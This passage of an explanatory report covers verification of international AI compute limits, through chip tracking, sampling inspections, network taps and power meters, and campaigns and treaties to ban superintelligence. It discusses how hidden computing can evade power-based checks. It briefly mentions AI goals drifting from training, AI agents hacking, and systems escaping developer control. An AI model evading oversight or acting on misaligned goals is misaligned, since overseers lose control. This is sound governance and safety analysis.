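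Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore register each new chip at the factory and track it to the data centre where its owner installs it. If tracking failed, they could stop production at a handful of sites.

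Large training runs also need many chips. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. At that rate, a developer needs about 32,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which the US government for a time required developers to report their runs.

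| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |

A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts usually has large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that detects data centres in these images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. A site that draws 0.3 megawatts uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be far easier to enforce than the 10²⁴ limit that some draft treaties propose.

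### Shavit's plan for inspecting a sample

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check training runs without inspecting every chip or making developers reveal their secrets. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Governments would track who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory, so that inspectors have a complete list from which to choose a sample.

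While a chip is in use, its built-in software (firmware) briefly stops it at random moments and copies the part of the AI model in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Changing the copy would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash.

Inspectors then choose chips at random. They check each serial number to confirm that the developer still has the chip. They also look for signs of tampering and read the stored codes. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

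Finally, the developer has to explain where each code came from by providing a protected record of the training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. The inspectors must confirm that this training would have produced the copy that the chip recorded. Repeating the run would take as much computing as the original, so they would have to rely on partial tests. If the record is genuine, it also shows how much computing power the developer used and what data it trained the model on.

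The sampling works because a large run involves many chips. If 1% of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, each chip inspectors choose has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The chance that all 300 chips in a sample were uninvolved is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspecting 300 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part, whether the country owns 100,000 chips or 10 million.

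If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, about 5% of the chips in a 30-day run will not have made one. This lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 94%.

The share of chips involved matters much more. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips. If they were all like the one in the example above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 0.16% of them for 90 days, and inspectors would need to check about 1,900 chips for a 95% chance of finding one used in the run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to check about 190,000.

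Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor the world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of discovering each run within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who can each check 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. With 20 million chips, Shavit's formula requires about 460 inspectors, which is still a small organisation by government standards.

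The plan has several gaps. A copy made before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a breach, so inspectors can be confident of catching only runs that reach about twice the limit. They can compensate by looking for runs half as large. If several owners each contributed a few chips to one run, inspectors would have to treat all their chips as a single pool. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to recognise AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use in 2023, and many lacked the necessary security features.

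### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, assume that any single verification method may fail. They divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so good checks on three tasks cannot make up for a poor check on the fourth.

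The researchers propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it checks | What it relies on | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which models, code and data the chips used | Chips that their owners cannot secretly alter | Basic versions existed but were probably hackable |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides trust and data that inspectors can read | Researchers still had to develop the taps and the analysis; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
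| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Whether the total amount of computing fits the declared work | Accurate estimates of the power each task needs, and secure computers to repeat some of the work | Important technical problems remained |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that employees know about | Employees who are willing and able to report it | Could begin soon, but effectiveness was unclear |
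| Interviews with employees | Any breach that employees know about | Employees who cannot all lie convincingly | Could begin soon, but effectiveness was unclear |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden data centres | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Inspectors can only install the sensors and taps at data centres they know about. To help find hidden sites, inspectors would also track chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them.

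Several imperfect layers of verification can catch many more breaches than one. If three layers each caught half of all breaches and failed independently, together they would catch 87.5%. Real failures may well be related, however. A government that can frighten employees out of reporting a breach can probably also coach them for interviews, so those two layers might fail together, though the intimidation would not affect a power meter.

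The layers that depend on people are the most readily available. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a forbidden project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But automated AI research reduces the number of people a project needs, and so the number who might report it. Baker and colleagues expect people will still have to build data centres and manage the work. They also suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with breaches and to report them, though a developer determined to cheat could remove that training.

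### Chips that record, and chips that refuse

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Several leading AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data while neither sees the other's. The chip then signs the result to show that it came from that program. In principle, a developer could use this to prove to inspectors how it trained a model, or let them test the model, without giving them a copy.

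Other hardware could also enforce the rules. Under offline licensing, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission. Inspectors would not have to find a hidden data centre to make its chips useless. But whoever issued the licences could withhold them to cripple a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, a country could license its own chips while inspectors counted the licences it issued.

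All this depends on chips that can resist a government with unlimited time to attack them, and chips have a poor record of resisting attacks. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips designed or made by companies it suspects.

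*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin group, gives this as a reason to put the new equipment outside the chip. A separate device can be much simpler than an AI chip. Both sides can inspect it, or make it together in an older type of factory. The researchers think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new security features might take several years to reach a useful share of the world's chips.

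### What the tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The partners in that pilot were willing, but an international agreement needs methods that also work against someone trying to defeat them.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much undeclared computing an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, could do without making its electricity reading inconsistent with the declared work. Power use is an imprecise guide to the amount of computing because some operations need much more energy than others.

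The upper limit on hidden work was 116% of the machine's stated capacity when inspectors had only a power reading. The limit can exceed 100% because the chip performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to state its capacity. The 116% figure combines worst-case assumptions that might not all hold at once, but the researchers showed that at least 41% was possible in practice. When they gave inspectors the most extra information and control, including the ability to repeat the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to about 6%.

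In a large data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, even 6% amounts to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is less than half of what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, but enough for 46 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Power meters could therefore help to enforce a high limit, while a low one would need more precise methods. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really happened, which inspectors would have to confirm in another way.

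Engineers have begun to build more complete systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, described two projects under way in 2026. Amodo was connecting network taps to a rack of NVIDIA's H200 chips and repeating some of the computations to see whether the results matched. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded team controlled the test plan there, tried to defeat the checks and was to publish its failures and successes. The Lucid project may be especially informative because the people trying to break the system do not work for the company that built it. Amodo's account gave no results from either project.

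### Breaches that remain hard to detect

Finding unknown data centres is the weakest part of the system, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory and monitor known data centres, but neither method does much to find chips hidden before the agreement began.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the data centres that hold only about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million with unknown owners. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses. Still, a million H100s would be enough for about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, so an agreement would need to start with a thorough count of existing chips.

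Outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips like the H100 if nobody is trying to hide them. Concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips. Their estimates rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Small training runs are hard to detect wherever they take place. Inspectors may mistake a small breach in a large, declared data centre for a measurement error, and several small breaches could add up to a large one. Spreading the work over many sites makes detection harder. Better algorithms also make it harder, because they would force the limit down.

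Inspectors who discover a forbidden model after its training ends may be unable to undo the harm, because its owner can copy it like any other file and run it on much less hardware than training required. Shavit suggested inspecting chips continuously and looking for runs well below the limit, so that governments could intervene before a developer finished. This would require more inspections, but it would be more useful than proving a violation after training was complete.

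### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have faced some of the same problems for decades. Countries use nuclear material in power stations as well as bombs, just as they use AI chips for both harmless and dangerous work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how countries have checked compliance with three kinds of agreement.

Under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it and monitor the sites. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, counted each other's weapons with satellites, and some of their treaties also allowed on-site inspections. A network of 300 stations monitors for banned nuclear tests by detecting the sound waves and particles that explosions produce.

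Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each kind. This is encouraging, but there were few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include undiscovered breaches.

The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and the IAEA now also investigates suspicious sites, often after tips from national intelligence agencies. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

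The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will. This is sensible, but nuclear inspectors had time to recover from their failure in Iraq. If AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, the first serious verification failure could be much harder to correct.

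Checking AI systems differs from nuclear inspection in what inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check independently against objective standards. No equivalent measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. An agreement can avoid this problem by limiting the size of training runs instead, which inspectors can check by counting chips. The limit protects people only as well as size predicts danger, and a country could obey it and still build something dangerous.

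### When openness makes a country less safe

Inspections can also create dangers. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the inspected side's security. Information that proves a country has few weapons may also show its enemy where to attack. If no level of transparency is both convincing and safe, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the Cold War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

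Inspecting AI facilities creates a risk of theft as well as attack. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, an inspector who copies a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, has taken the model itself. Learning a developer's algorithms would also help a rival catch up. The location of a data centre is less sensitive. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing data centre locations may be acceptable too.

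Researchers have proposed several ways to show less while proving the same thing. The most ambitious, by Harack and colleagues, uses a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together:

1. While a country's chips are working, trusted hardware produces codes that fix what data and programs they used without revealing them.
2. The country sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. The codes prove that it has not substituted something else.
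3. Computers there run the other side's secret tests on the data, and only the result comes out. Neither side sees the other's secrets.

The result could be as short as "compliant" or "not compliant". Baker and colleagues would also restrict how much information can leave such a building, so that even a dishonest inspector could not send out a whole model. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, because people could erase an AI's memory afterwards. Both countries would have to trust the AI inspector, which may be difficult if they made the agreement because they do not trust advanced AI.

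Simpler precautions would also help protect secrets during inspections. Countries can keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near it. They can use the same inspection devices, publish the designs and take some devices apart at random to look for hidden spying equipment. They can also agree to delay some checks until the information is less sensitive, though that gives a cheater more time.

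These measures reduce but do not remove the conflict between openness and security. They work best for civilian data centres. Harack and colleagues expect checking detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very difficult even after five years of serious effort, because the devices move around and armies have strong reasons to keep them secret. This difficulty supports Katzke and Futerman's advice to negotiate limits on superintelligence separately.

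### How long it would take, and what it would cost

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious work, and that a few years might be enough. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote in 2026 that none of the main verification technologies was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

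The early research is cheap compared with AI development. IFP estimates that a modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a complete rack more than $3 million and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to provide such equipment, fund prizes and build a fully verifiable data centre. Some prizes would reward teams for cheating on mock agreements undetected and for exposing other teams that cheat.

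Installing the technology everywhere would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20 million of today's advanced chips would cost about $600 billion, though many newer ones might not need replacing. Adding devices to existing chips should be cheaper, but the most precise monitoring could require one device per chip, or millions in total. Inspections would cost less. Baker's rough calculations suggest that checking chips in data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections that countries already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

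Time may be a greater problem than money. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, according to IFP. If governments began five years of serious work at the end of 2026, they would finish in late 2031. An agreement that took effect before then would have to rely more on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and large-scale inspections.

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can tell what its chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt. Pacing AI development needs more sophisticated verification than halting it, because inspectors have to distinguish permitted from forbidden AI work on the same machines. IFP warns that without better tools, governments that wanted only to pace AI development might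 have to pause it.

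## Campaigns to stop or ban superintelligence

Better inspection tools are useful only if governments want an agreement that requires inspections. Since 2023, several groups have tried to persuade governments to seek one through protests, briefings for lawmakers, petitions, a bestselling book and a lawsuit. In that time, the main demand has changed from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date.

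### PauseAI, Stop AI and the marches

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter, is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI" and keeps its protests legal. It also lobbies. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, demonstrates in Washington and meets members of Congress.

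Elmore expelled some early members who wanted to break the law to get attention. Two of them, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI in 2024 to campaign for a permanent ban. The slogan for a protest at OpenAI in July 2025 was "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", according to the group's press release (Stop AI, 2025). The group's tactics led to arrests and news coverage. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in San Francisco. In December Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

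In September 2025 Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company stopped work, but the London protesters had asked only that Demis Hassabis publicly promise to pause if every other laboratory did. In January 2026 Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos he would be open to a conditional pause. Stop The AI Race, the campaign Trazzi later organised, cites this as progress, though nobody can show that the strike caused it.

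The campaign's first San Francisco march, in March 2026, drew nearly 200 people according to *‘Stop the AI Race’* (exchange4media, 2026) and "dozens" according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). On 11 July protesters marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. They asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined because the demand was so precise, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan, 2026).

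A conditional promise commits a company to almost nothing unless its rivals make it too. It could still help in a stag hunt, because each side mainly needs to know that the others would hold back. Its weak point is the word "credibly", which raises all the problems of verification. A chief executive who thinks Chinese companies will never agree can also make the promise without expecting to have to act on it.

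Two incidents have raised the question of whether the movement encourages violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument over nonviolence, and then disappeared. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect, who had posted on their online forums, had never been a member.

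Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought ignoring their concerns could encourage extremism. Two cases are too few to settle this, but they do make PauseAI's strict rule against breaking the law look prudent.

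### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, works almost entirely by talking to politicians. It began contacting British lawmakers in December 2024, with about three staff and no existing contacts. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza, reports that 125 lawmakers had signed the group's statement by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the uncommitted politicians who met its staff later signed. The post recommends giving ControlAI more money and was written by members of a community that works with the group, so there is more reason to be cautious about its praise than about its figures.

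The signatories agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a ban. ControlAI then drafted a bill that included a ban, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined. Somewhat fewer lawmakers openly supported the ban than the vaguer call for regulation, though some may not have seen the second letter.

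For comparison, lgonza cites the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Britain passed a climate law within three and a half years. ControlAI has gained supporters quickly for a small team working on an unfamiliar subject, but mostly among lawmakers who cannot pass a bill without the government's support. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

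ControlAI also works abroad. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and a slightly larger American team briefed 18 members of Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a US ban on superintelligence that two other members, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed in September 2026.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

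The fullest argument for a ban is a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published in September 2025. They start from the claim that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody chooses the goals that training produces. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced a species that invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Likewise, they argue, an AI trained to be helpful might want something only loosely connected to helping people, and the difference would become obvious once it had the power to get what it wanted.

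Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that nobody would survive the first failure. The book develops this into an engineering argument that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. Space probes pose a similar problem because nobody can repair them after launch, and they often fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips like the H100 would take about 1,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit this low because nobody knows how little computing power a superintelligence would need with better algorithms.

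The philosopher William MacAskill found the comparison with evolution weak because developers can examine a model, change its training and try again, which evolution could not do. He also objected that the book treats any flaw in an AI's goals as fatal. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the "one try" problem depends on a sudden leap in capability, an assumption the book barely defends. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from each failure before the next system arrives.

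Collier's objection and Nora Belrose's similar argument against a pause have become weaker since AI began to speed up its own development. Even so, the book makes a better case for a serious risk than for the near certainty in its title. But many people would consider even a 10% chance of extinction reason enough for a ban.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The 2023 letter's limit soon went out of date because several companies trained models stronger than GPT-4. By then, a pause at the GPT-4 level would have stopped routine updates to products people used every day. A ban on superintelligence would affect only a technology that leading companies say they want to build but have not yet built. People can support such a ban and still want AI for medicine and science.

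The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of AI companies, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples included launching nuclear weapons, impersonating people and copying itself without permission. The call left the choice of prohibitions to governments, so people who disagreed about superintelligence could sign it. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

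On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should last until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and keep the result under control.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak signed the statement, as they had earlier appeals. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists new signatories from outside AI and technology: the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many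 as the 2023 letter. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the one-sentence warning about extinction, did not sign this statement.

In March 2026 the institute followed it with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The declaration repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds principles on child safety, concentrated power and company liability. These additions may widen the coalition further, since people worried about present harms complained in 2023 that talk of superintelligence left out those harms.

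### Who would lift the ban?

Russell described the October statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If so, its effect depends almost entirely on its two conditions, and it does not specify who would judge whether either has been met.

There is no scientific consensus today, since AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of a catastrophe. It is harder to say what would count as a consensus later. The people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company that built it and may own shares in that company, while independent scientists often lack access to the model. An international panel like the one that assesses climate science could weigh the evidence and publish any dissent, but it would have to make a prediction about a machine that nobody had built. The statement also requires consensus that the work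 *will* be done safely, so the panel would have to judge both whether a safe method existed and whether developers could be trusted to use it.

"Public buy-in" could mean opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. It is also unclear whose buy-in counts, since a superintelligence built in California would affect people who have no vote there. Because the statement requires both conditions, either scientists or the public could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. Supporters may think that is right, given the stakes, but it makes the proposal closer to a halt than Russell's description implies.

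The policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised the statement for not explaining how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but a law would need to specify who judges whether its terms are met.

### What the ban would cover, and whom it would help

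The institute has not defined superintelligence consistently. Its website describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but its press release uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". A model that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but could not run a business might meet the press release's definition but not the website's.

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. The definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition avoids arguments about which skills matter, but nobody can safely build such a system to find out whether it qualifies, so the bill also monitors and restricts the precursors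 of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by counting chips, which is much easier to enforce but would put a great deal of harmless computing under supervision.

Critics also argue that fear of extinction helps the largest companies. Andrew Ng said in October 2023 that some of them were spreading this fear to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Licences and safety tests do carry this risk, because big companies can afford them more easily. The argument is less convincing against a ban on superintelligence, which would deny the leading companies their main goal while letting smaller ones catch up. A pause on all frontier training would be more likely than a ban to protect the leaders, if it also stopped their competitors from reaching the same level.

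### What the polls measure

Americans' answers depend heavily on the question. The results below come from Hardin; Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026); a separate Pew survey (2026); Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026); Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026); and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

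| Question, in brief | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 (Pew) | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | US adults, published October 2026 (AP-NORC) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | US adults, 22–28 June 2026 (Pew) | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
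| Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | US adults, published October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 64% agreed |
| Do you support the Sanders–Casar bill? | US voters, published September 2026 | 68% did |
| Which of 13 issues do you care about? | 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | AI came last, though half said it was moving too fast |

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want better regulation rather than a ban. The institute's question about superintelligence is easy to agree with, because few people would want to build it before it was safe. Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll found only that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% could include people who were undecided or wanted ordinary safety rules.

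Concern about the pace of AI crosses party lines. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These figures offer little support for politicians' claims that voters want them to win the AI race.

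However, the campaigns have not obviously changed many minds. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT and the first open letters. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Because the question is about daily life, the answers could fail to reflect a growing fear of superintelligence. But AI ranked last among 13 issues in a poll for a new group launched by the AI safety advocate Alex Bores, which suggests that most voters who dislike the pace of AI will not choose a candidate because of it.

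### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: recursive self-improvement, building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment.

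Plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. The advocacy groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). As evidence of danger, they cite recent hacking by AI agents and the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

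The case looks strongest on harm that has already happened. Hacking is illegal, and a judge could order a company to prevent its agents from doing it. Forbidding research that no legislature has banned, because of a future catastrophe, would be a much bigger step. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October asked for something narrower. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

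Even a complete victory for the nonprofits would bind only the five companies, leaving Amazon and every Chinese developer free to continue. The Center for AI Safety wrote its 2023 statement to help experts talk openly about the worst risks, but the suit may make executives more guarded because it gives them a legal reason to say less.

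## Draft treaties and deterrence

Stopping every developer, not just the five companies in the lawsuit, would require governments to either bind their rivals by agreement or deter them with a threat.

### Agencies and joint laboratories

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes many similar proposals, some of which would control chips much as governments now control uranium and plutonium.

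The comparison with the IAEA has an important weakness. Under the nuclear treaty, five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while the other members accept inspections, but an AI agency would have to start with the most powerful countries. The IAEA also cannot punish anyone itself. It refers serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, where the same five powers have vetoes.

Other researchers preferred a joint laboratory like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European countries run together. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the strictest version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in October 2023. It would have the sole right to build advanced AI. This would end the race if it worked, but governments would still have to inspect everyone else to enforce the monopoly. The consortium's researchers could also take what they learned back to their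 own countries.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on training, an emergency hotline, protection for whistleblowers and a promise to share the benefits of safe AI. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) proposed similar measures in stages. Governments would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then set up an international system with its own inspectors, laboratory and court, and only then develop more powerful AI under human control.

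### The most detailed draft

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has 15 articles, each with a commentary.

The United States and China would join the agreement first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The two countries would therefore press all others to join, offering security and access to AI chips and threatening sanctions if necessary.

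The two founders would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful countries. The council would decide by consensus, and each of its members could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinated inspections. The council could also amend the treaty without a vote by the treaty's other members. This might reassure Washington and Beijing, but other countries would have to accept rules that those two could rewrite together.

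The main limits are as follows. The draft measures chips in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
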